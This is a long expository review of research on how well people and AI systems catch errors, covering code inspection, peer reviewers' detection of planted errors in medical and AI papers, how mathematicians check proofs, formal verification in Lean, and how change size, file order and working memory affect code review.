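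Basili and Selby found that how well people judge their own success at finding faults depends partly on the method they use. After each session, they asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had found. The estimates of those who had read the code correlated well with the percentage they had actually found (r = 0.79). The correlation was weaker for structural testing (r = 0.57), and there was none for functional testing. Reading a program closely enough to say what each part does may make people more aware of which parts they haven't understood. But a high correlation shows only that people who found more faults also tended to give higher estimates. It would be just as high if every reader had overestimated by 20 percentage points.

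Fagan suggested a more reliable way to estimate how many errors remain, using the detection rate from earlier inspections. If a team usually finds half of the errors and has just found ten in one module, about ten more probably remain. A long list of corrections is therefore a warning sign, and Fagan advised companies to consider reinspecting or even rewriting the modules with the most errors per line. A detection rate calculated from known errors will be too high, so the estimate of what remains will be too low. The estimate can also mislead when the mix of errors changes. A team that catches most typing slips but hardly any omissions could find ten slips, expect a few more, and not realize that the program leaves out a whole category of customers.

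## How many flaws do peer reviewers find in research papers?

Before a journal publishes a research paper, its editor usually asks a few researchers in the same field to review it. Each peer reviewer normally reads the paper alone, writes a report on its merits and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. This task is broader than a code inspector's. Journals don't normally ask reviewers to list every error, but several experimenters have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers' reports mentioned.

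### Planted errors in medical papers

*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) tested two changes to reviewing at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The 221 reviewers who took part commented on about two of the test paper's eight weaknesses on average. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent 262 reviewers a paper with ten major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors.

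Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe the largest experiment, which had 607 BMJ reviewers, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published reports of randomised trials, all comparing ways of organising medical care, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers got the papers one at a time, four to six months apart, with the BMJ's standard guidance and three weeks to respond. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely.

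Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report the results in more detail in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made only a small difference. The slight rise may also be partly due to dropout. Reviewers who completed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from a somewhat better group.

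Reviewers varied widely in how many major errors they found. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 (Houghton, 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*), so it was not unusual for one reviewer to find four or five and another to find one or none. Reviewers mentioned only about one of the five minor errors in each paper, though they may have thought some too trivial to report.

In all three papers, the major error that reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the way researchers assigned patients to treatments could have made the groups different from the start. Medical researchers learn to check for this in any trial. If about half of the reviewers reported it in the first paper, then on average about 26% reported each of the other eight errors. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. Those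 are presumably harder to catch because the reader needs knowledge of the subject that isn't in the paper.

### Do reviewers stop once they have found enough?

Reviewers may report fewer errors than they noticed or could have found, because a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for a fourth. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She was responding to Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, who had written that none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight errors in a test paper. Smith appears to have been describing the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, although the number of reviewers doesn't match.

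Greenhalgh had been one of the reviewers and hadn't known that it was a test. She recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more detail, but they never asked. She was sure that many other reviewers had also written just enough "to hole the paper below the waterline" and returned to their own work.

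The experimental results fit her account quite well. Reviewers reported about two errors out of eight, just over three out of ten, and between 2.6 and 3 out of nine. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions another study, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If that is an average, each reader found about two. People who stopped when they had enough to say might report two or three errors in any bad paper, whereas people who kept looking to the end would normally find more when there were more to find. But the errors differed between studies, and the 39 discrepancies may have been harder to spot.

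Schroter and colleagues' data allow a more direct test of whether reviewers reported few errors because they stopped after finding a fatal one. The papers were so poor that rejection was the right recommendation. Reviewers who didn't recommend it had apparently found no fatal error, so if stopping early explained the low counts, they should have reported more errors than those who did. They reported fewer. For each of the three papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the rest. Reviewers of the first paper reported 2.58 errors on average, so those who didn't recommend rejecting it must have averaged fewer. They missed more than 70% of the major errors, and stopping early is unlikely to explain that.

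The objection still holds for the reviewers who recommended rejection. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so this group could have reported more errors than the others even if many of its members stopped early. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. The 29% average therefore probably understates what these reviewers could have found, by an unknown amount, and overstates what the others found.

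Reviewers were better at recommending rejection than at finding errors. About two thirds of them recommended rejecting the first paper, but the other third would have accepted it, at least after revision, despite its nine major errors. It is hard to tell how much skill the rejections show, because the reviewers were not sent a sound paper for comparison, and one who rejected everything would have been right all three times.

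These papers were also much worse than the ones the BMJ usually sends out for review. In a more typical paper with only one serious flaw, the reviewer's verdict depends on whether she notices it. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that the papers were based on published articles. A few of them assumed this meant the papers were good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder for errors.

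### What gets past peer review

Published corrections are a poor guide to how many errors remain in the literature, because many readers who notice an error don't report it. Houghton cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications but only 13% had reported one. Researchers have to search published papers for errors to get a fuller count.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (December 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check a random sample of 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. They told it to ignore matters of judgment such as novelty and writing quality. In a second pass, the same model checked each suspected mistake, discarded false alarms and marked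 the mistakes that might affect the results or mislead a typical reader.

The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. More than half were in mathematics or formulas. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one potentially serious mistake. If the model's flags are correct, the residual error rate of peer review at these venues is close to 100% counting any mistake, and about 27% counting only potentially serious ones.

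The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. Many of the false flags came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign and the model flagged the resulting formula. The researchers read the model's explanation before judging each flag, which may have made them more inclined to agree. They also chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially serious flag, so the share of correct flags could be different in the rest.

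To measure how many errors the model misses, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, six to a copy. The model found 60% of them. If it finds natural errors at the same rate, and 83% of its flags are correct, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. A 2021 ICLR paper contained a theorem that its method always produces different outputs for different graphs. After the model flagged a step in the proof, the researchers constructed two simple graphs for which the method produces the same output, showing that the theorem itself was false. In a 2020 ICLR paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

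The number of flagged mistakes per paper has also risen, from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the NeurIPS figure still rose when the model read only the first ten pages. Authors may be making more mistakes, reviewers may be catching fewer, or papers may contain more mathematics and so more chances for error. These counts can't be used to work out what share of mistakes reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they caught before publication or noticed but considered too small to mention.

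### How AI reviewers do on planted errors

Two studies from November 2026 measured how well AI systems find planted errors in research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 systems, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about pre-registration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that they were missing.

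In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100%. The best of the 12 AI reviewers found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers.

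| Who looked for errors | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in Godlee and colleagues' experiment | 8 in a medical paper | About 25% |
| Reviewers in Baxt and colleagues' experiment | 10 major ones in a medical paper | About 33% |
| Reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' experiment | 9 major ones in each of three medical papers | 29% to 33% |
| GPT-5, tested by Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in copies of five AI papers | 60% |
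| 11 AI systems, tested by Litvak | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| 12 AI systems, tested by Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers | 1% to 81% |

The people and the AI systems in the table reviewed different papers with different errors, so their scores can't be compared directly. The medical reviewers faced major flaws in the design and reporting of trials, whereas many of the errors in the AI tests were small changes to a number, formula or citation. Scores also depend on how hard the experimenter makes the errors to find. Litvak threw out a first set because the models found nearly all of them, then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. The models in both November studies now have newer versions, so AI can probably score higher.

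Detailed instructions also made a large difference. With one sentence asking for a referee report, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 11% in the machine-learning papers. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave it 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it found 37% and 51%. GPT-5.5 did much better than Gemini with the one-sentence request, and the longer instructions improved its results only on the machine-learning papers, from 64% to 81%. The one-sentence request is closer to what a journal asks of a human reviewer. People may also find more errors when that is their whole task, as Harris and Perfetti's proofreaders did, so the low human scores may partly reflect what the journals asked for.

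The AI systems often missed errors that can't be detected from the paper alone, as the BMJ's reviewers seem to have done. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors. No other system found more than 27%. In the machine learning papers, several systems found almost 60% without retrieving anything, probably because the models already knew more of that literature.

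None of the three experiments with medical reviewers yields a false alarm rate, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, about 51 per paper. It would have needed only a small part of these to identify the 71 planted errors it caught, and nobody checked whether the others were right.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false complaints by running the systems on copies of the papers without planted errors. A panel of language models, helped by software for the mathematics and numbers, then judged each complaint. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. This is a share of complaints, not a false alarm rate. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often. Among the stronger systems' mathematical complaints, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints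 about general issues such as contradictions between sections.

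## How reliably can people tell valid proofs from invalid ones?

Mathematical proofs come closer than trial reports or spreadsheets to a pure test of how well people check reasoning, because the whole argument is on the page and a reader with enough knowledge and time can check all of it. Peer reviewers of a medical trial, by contrast, have to take its data on trust. Most studies of proof checking are small and use short proofs, but their participants range from first-year students to research mathematicians.

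### Students and mathematicians compared

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments. Each was meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, but Selden and Selden considered only one valid. At first, the undergraduates' verdicts were no better than chance. They focused more on surface features, such as the algebra, than on the logic. Their verdicts improved during the interview, when the researchers' questions made them reconsider. They may have had some of the necessary knowledge but not used it at first, though rereading the arguments might have helped even without the questions.

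Readers can also reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes an experiment by Alcock and Weber (2005) in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

Two later studies tested experts on Selden and Selden's four arguments. Weber asked eight mathematicians at an American university to think aloud while they judged these and up to four harder proofs. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at a British university to judge the same four arguments, one of Weber's harder proofs and a new proof from calculus, with no time limit. The table shows how many people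 rejected each argument.

| Argument | 8 US mathematicians | 12 UK mathematicians | 18 UK students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with several errors | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming what it should prove | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain kind, with one false claim | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Divisibility by 3, correct but clumsily written | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Divisibility by 3, with a key step unexplained | 5 | 7 | 14 |
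| A calculus formula, with unclear assumptions | not used | 6 | 7 |

The mathematicians rejected the three clearly flawed arguments in all 60 verdicts. The students rejected them 48% of the time and rejected the clumsy but correct proof 39% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, so the students could barely tell the flawed arguments from the correct one. They most often rejected the argument with the unexplained step, which contains hardly any algebra, while most of them accepted the circular one, which contains more. This fits Selden and Selden's view that students judge a proof by its surface features.

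### How mathematicians read a proof

The step "n is even, so n² is even" depends on the rule that any multiple of an even number is even. Researchers call such a rule a warrant. Authors leave most warrants unstated because proofs would otherwise be far too long. For each step, the reader has to notice that it needs a warrant, work out what the warrant is, and judge whether it is true.

Inglis and Alcock recorded where students and mathematicians looked as they read proofs. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulas in total, so the percentages differ because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.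 A reader looking for a warrant would go back to the previous line like this to see how the current one follows.

To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often people reading the proof about primes looked from a line to the one before and back again. Mathematicians did this about 15 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, such as definitions, while students did it 5 more times. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the proof has six steps that need a warrant and only two that don't, so anyone who looks back more often throughout the proof will show a larger difference. We also can't tell from eye movements why someone looked back.

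Weber's recordings show more clearly what mathematicians do when they question a step. His participants read 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned, and accepted 122 at once without comment. They rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first but convinced themselves that the statements were right, with a rigorous proof in only 15 cases. In 33 they sketched an informal reason, and in 19 they relied on examples. After trying only a = 2, one mathematician accepted the true claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even number a.

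Seven of the eight mathematicians began by checking a proof's structure, meaning what it assumes and whether the method could establish the theorem. This is how they caught the circular argument, which is supposed to prove that n is a multiple of 3 but starts by writing n as 3m. Some also said that they skim the whole proof first, but Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this when they tracked mathematicians' eye movements. On average, their mathematicians had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not. Readers can often recognise the structure from the opening assumption, so they may check it first without skimming. Mathematicians may skim research papers, which are much longer, but their descriptions of how they read are not reliable evidence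 on their own.

### A flawed proof, step by step

Some primes, such as 5, 13 and 17, leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. There are infinitely many of them, but the following argument, reworded from the one in both studies, fails to prove it:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together and add 4. Call the result a.
3. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
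4. Any number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1.
5. No prime on the list divides a, because each divides the product but not the 4.
6. So a has no prime factor with remainder 1, which contradicts line 4.

Line 4 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The claim is tempting partly because any number that leaves remainder 3 does have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. A proof much like this one works for those primes.

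A reader who checks only the structure will find nothing wrong, since proof by contradiction is a valid method. Checking the calculations won't reveal the error either, because lines 2 and 3 are correct.

Looking for a warrant does reveal the problem. The number a is odd, so if it had no prime factor with remainder 1, all its prime factors would leave remainder 3. Line 4 is justified only if this is impossible, but 3 × 3 = 9 shows that it can happen.

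Testing examples also works if the reader tries more than one. The number 5 fits the claim, but 9, the next number with remainder 1, doesn't. A reader could also try the construction in line 2. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9. If the list were 5 and 13, a would be 69, which is 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3. A number theorist might suspect line 4 before checking anything, knowing that this method works for remainder 3 but not for remainder 1.

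### Why experts disagree

Selden and Selden thought that mathematicians agree almost completely about which proofs are valid, but they hadn't tested any mathematicians. In the later studies, experts disagreed about three of the six arguments in the table. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some experts may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case they would probably agree after a short discussion. Alternatively, the experts may have different standards for what a proof has to explain.

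Weber's interviews about the unexplained step support the second explanation. The proof goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The step is correct because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight mathematicians saw that this theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student on an introductory course could use it without stating it. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one wouldn't decide without knowing what the student had already learned.

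Mathematicians had similar doubts about the calculus proof. One objected that it was unclear how the proof defined e and the logarithm, and another thought it was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions. Some objections to the clumsy proof were about style. Read strictly, that proof also leaves out n = 1 and n = 2, because it considers only numbers that are 1 or 2 more than a positive multiple of 3. One line would fix this, so whether the omission makes the proof invalid is again a question of standards.

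These disagreements probably didn't arise from missed errors, because the same mathematicians caught every clear mistake. But the studies involved only 20 mathematicians and proofs of undergraduate difficulty. Even at that level, four of Weber's eight participants couldn't confirm one step in a harder proof, which was valid and 20 lines long, although one of the four thought the proof was probably right.

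### How referees check research papers

Research papers are much longer, and the referees who check them for journals read only some parts closely. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and about 100 referees' technical reports. Most papers get a single referee, who spends eight to ten hours on average, although one interviewee once spent six weeks doing nothing else.

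Referees seldom read a paper line by line. They look for the step that depends on the new idea, and experts may know in advance where it is. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because the main difficulty had to be there. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the method, or when the level of detail suddenly changes. They skip parts that seem plausible, and they may check less carefully if they trust the author. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

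Referees rarely find outright mistakes. More often they report a gap, a step they can't follow. Authors can usually fill the gap by adding detail, but sometimes the step contains an error. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles questions, and one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Wiles later repaired. Katz had missed the same problem when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

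Sometimes the referee can't identify an error and the author can't convince the referee that there isn't one. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, had been online for more than a decade when Greiffenhagen wrote about it, and mathematicians were still divided over it.

These interviews can't show how often referees catch errors, and referees may misremember how they read. But if they do skip what seems plausible, errors will tend to survive in passages that look routine. According to the editors, mathematicians usually discover such errors later, when they try to use the result. Often the author finds the mistake.

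### How well experts grade AI-written proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI-written proofs for competition problems in *The Open Proof Corpus*. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, with an official solution for comparison when one was available. About 43% of the proofs were correct.

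Only 114 of the models' more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. Some of the errors looked like ordinary algebra. One model correctly showed that a sum is at least 3, subtracted a third of the sum from 3, and concluded that the result is at least 2, when it is actually at most 2.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. Judges who guessed at random, calling 43% of proofs correct, would have agreed about half the time. To estimate how often a judge is wrong, the researchers assumed that each judge errs with the same probability p, independently of the other. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

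(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. If judges are equally likely to be wrong about correct and incorrect proofs, about 6.5% of the proofs they accept are incorrect.

The true figure could be higher, because judges, like code inspectors, may tend to miss the same errors and so agree that a flawed proof is correct. Judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too complex or convoluted, which would have removed some of the hardest cases.

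The coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors one judge had overlooked. Weber's interviews suggest the opposite about short proofs. The judges here had detailed guidelines on how much a proof could leave out, so differing standards probably mattered less. The proofs were also harder to check than the short ones.

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving judges a summary, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, that pointed out possible gaps and errors without giving a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Because the summaries might bias the judges, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's. The two agreed about equally often before and after the change, which is some evidence against bias. But the researchers didn't measure whether the summaries improved detection, for example by giving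 them to only some of the judges. If both judges of a proof read the same summary, they may have overlooked the same errors, which would make the 5% estimate too low.

### When a computer checks the steps

Even years of refereeing can leave some doubt. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After five years, the leader of the refereeing team said he was "99% certain" it was correct.

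Mathematicians can remove this kind of doubt by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The author states the theorem, defines its terms and spells out the proof in enough detail for a program to check that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program would reject the flawed proof about primes at line 4, because no valid argument can establish a false claim. Anyone relying on the theorem doesn't have to read the proof, but does need to check that the formal statement and definitions match what the author meant, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

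This can save years of reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. At ten seconds per line, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read the proof's 17 million lines of Lean. But the result is certain. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

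A version posted on November 25 has 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed this version too. Mathematicians don't need to read the proof to know that the hypothesis is true, though a shorter one may help them understand why.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. That statement is short and familiar to mathematicians, but other formal statements are easier to get wrong. *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from standard test sets that people had already checked. One statement is false because it leaves out a minus sign. Another should say that the minimum value of an expression is 12, but says only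 that the expression is never less than 12.

People will probably notice the missing minus sign, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. The statement about the minimum is more dangerous because it is true. Lean will accept a proof of it, and a careless reader may think that someone has proved the original claim.

Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to rank three formal versions of each of 100 mathematical statements. The two people ranked all three versions in the same order for 38% of the simpler statements and 22% of the more complex ones. This suggests that people find formal statements hard to compare, even ones only a few lines long. These figures are not error rates, since ranking three versions is harder than judging one right or wrong, and a ranking can also reflect how clearly each version is written.

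## How do length, position, fatigue and rarity of errors affect detection?

Experimenters usually give people short texts with many errors. Shafto's passages contained an error about every 15 words. Documents that people check at work are often much longer and mostly correct, so laboratory detection rates may overstate the share of errors people catch in them. Checkers may rush through a long document, read the last pages less closely, get tired, or stop expecting to find errors. Experiments show that position and rarity can affect detection, though those on rarity used images instead of text. Most of the evidence on reading speed is correlational.

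### How errors add up

If a document contains five errors and a checker has a 60% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, her chance of catching all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten errors, it is 0.6%. To have an even chance of catching all five, she would need an 87% chance of catching each one.

The true share of checkers who find all five errors could be higher or lower than this, even if the average detection rate is 60%. If half of all checkers catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 40%, about 17% will find all five, because about a third of the better group will. But if three of the errors are easy (90% detection) and two are hard (15%), fewer than 2% of checkers will find all five. Such differences in difficulty may be why none of the developers who checked Anderson's spreadsheet found all 14 errors.

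A checker who only has to decide whether to reject a document needs to notice just one error. If the document has five errors and she has a 60% chance of catching each, she has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If it has one error, her chance is 60%. A good author's document with one serious mistake is therefore more likely to get through than a bad author's document with several.

### Do slower readers find more?

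Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246). The programmers had used the Personal Software Process, a method in which they review their own designs and code and record how long they take and what they find. When they reviewed at the recommended speed of 200 lines per hour or less, they found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Review speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for differences in the programmers' ability.

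This evidence is correlational, because the programmers chose how fast to read. Examining a defect and writing it down takes time, so finding many defects slows a review. This could make slow reading look more effective than it is.

Programmers often cite stricter-sounding limits from the 2,500 reviews at Cisco that Panko mentions. Fifty developers carried out those reviews in ten months, and Smart Bear, whose reviewing software Cisco was using, analyzed them. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines per hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

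These limits are based on how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines, not on the share of defects they caught. The defect counts came from a sample of 300 reviews, according to Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines per hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

A low defect count can mean that reviewers missed a lot or that the code had few defects. Large changes often include code that someone has only moved, which people can read quickly and which probably contains few new errors. Smart Bear considered this kind of ambiguity in another result. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects. The authors might have corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have stopped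 reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had corrected their own mistakes, but the article describes no such check for its results on size or speed.

Smart Bear derived the time limit from the size and rate limits, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines per hour takes one hour. The article adds that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but gives no data for this.

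*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides better evidence that the size of a code change affects detection. In the experiment, 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor. The changes showed them 31 lines of new code with three defects, 233 lines with ten, and 490 lines with nine. Most of the defects were planted. The researchers compared how often developers found one kind of defect that appeared in both small and large changes, a pair of values passed to a function in the wrong order. Developers were significantly more likely to find it in the small change.

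Everyone reviewed the small change first, as a warm-up, so they may have done worse on the large ones partly because they were getting tired. But they knew the code least at the start, which should have made the small change harder.

### Do people miss more errors near the end?

Programmers usually review changes in a tool that lists the files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list.

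To test whether a file's position affects what reviewers find, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and one in the last, without mentioning them to the reviewers. One was a corner-case bug, which affects only a value at the edge of a range. The comments promised a 10% discount to customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" statement that doubled the shipping cost to the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, which were identical except that the first and last files swapped places.

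| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Detection of the corner-case bug fell from 61% to 36%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers report the same result as 64% lower odds of detection. The difference for the missing break was in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Across both versions, 34 people found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the bug in the last.

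One likely reason is that people spent less time on the last file, which was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. When asked afterwards, about three quarters said that a bug's position had not influenced whether they found it.

The results also provide a small test of whether a checker catches each error independently. If the two bugs were caught independently, about 25 people should have found both, given how many found each one, and 26 did. This result doesn't show that independence holds in general. Better reviewers should be more likely to find both bugs, but some people may have stopped looking after finding one, and these effects could have cancelled out.

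Data from real projects show a weaker pattern. In 219,476 sets of changes to open-source software, Fregnan and colleagues found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and other differences. But comments are a poor measure of detection, because people also comment on style or ask questions.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. The average position was 8.95 for files with a later bug fix and 8.58 for the others, a very small difference.

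Even this difference may have little to do with reviewers' attention. Only a change to at least 30 files can have a file in 30th position, and such large changes may be riskier for other reasons. The measure of missed bugs is also rough. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the programmers' notes, and the bug might have arisen elsewhere or long before the review. The measure implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all files, which would be surprising.

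The same data only partly support the advice to keep changes small. Later bug fixes were most common, at around 60%, for changes to two or three files and for changes to 20 or more. They were least common, at 35%, for changes to ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Since programmers decide how to divide their work, the changes probably also differed in ways unrelated to review.

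*Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), by the same researchers, reports a survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9% of whom were concerned that the default file order might make them miss bugs. They may be right to worry, but the stronger evidence is the experiment, which covers only two bugs in one short piece of code. The effect might be larger for readers of an argument, because they usually have to read from the beginning, or smaller, because the conclusion comes at the end and attracts attention.

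### Is the problem tiredness or memory?

Detection can get worse during a session because the checker is tiring. Psychologists have studied this mostly in watch-keeping, where someone monitors a display, such as a radar screen, for occasional signals. People tend to miss more signals as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. It is reasonable to expect something similar in a person who has been checking documents for hours, but a reader always has something to think about and can slow down, go back or take a break, whereas a watch-keeper has to wait for a signal that may disappear.

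The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues can't show whether readers tire in this way. People may have spent less time on the last file because they were tired, wanted to finish, or already understood the code. To isolate the effect of tiredness, researchers would need to give some people a break before the last file.

Even a fresh checker can miss an error if finding it requires her to keep too much in mind at once. People hold information in working memory while they think about it, and its capacity is limited. Baum and colleagues measured this capacity in 45 of their developers by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic, then compared the scores with the defects each developer had found.

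Six of the 22 defects in the three changes were "delocalized", meaning a reviewer had to combine information from several places to find them. In the small change, for example, a function for moving a column took the old position and then the new one, but another part of the program passed them in the opposite order, so each part looked fine on its own. Developers with better working memory tended to find more of the delocalized defects, although the association was only moderate, and there was almost none for the other defects.

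This finding is correlational too, because researchers can't assign people a better memory. People with high memory scores may also be better at programming or more willing to concentrate on a long task. But these advantages should help with every kind of defect, and the association was largely confined to delocalized ones, which suggests that memory itself plays a part.

If so, a break won't solve the whole problem. Putting related pieces of code next to each other might help more, since the reader would have less to remember. Baum and colleagues tested this by randomly varying the order in which developers saw the parts of each large change, but they had fewer participants than planned and couldn't draw a reliable conclusion.

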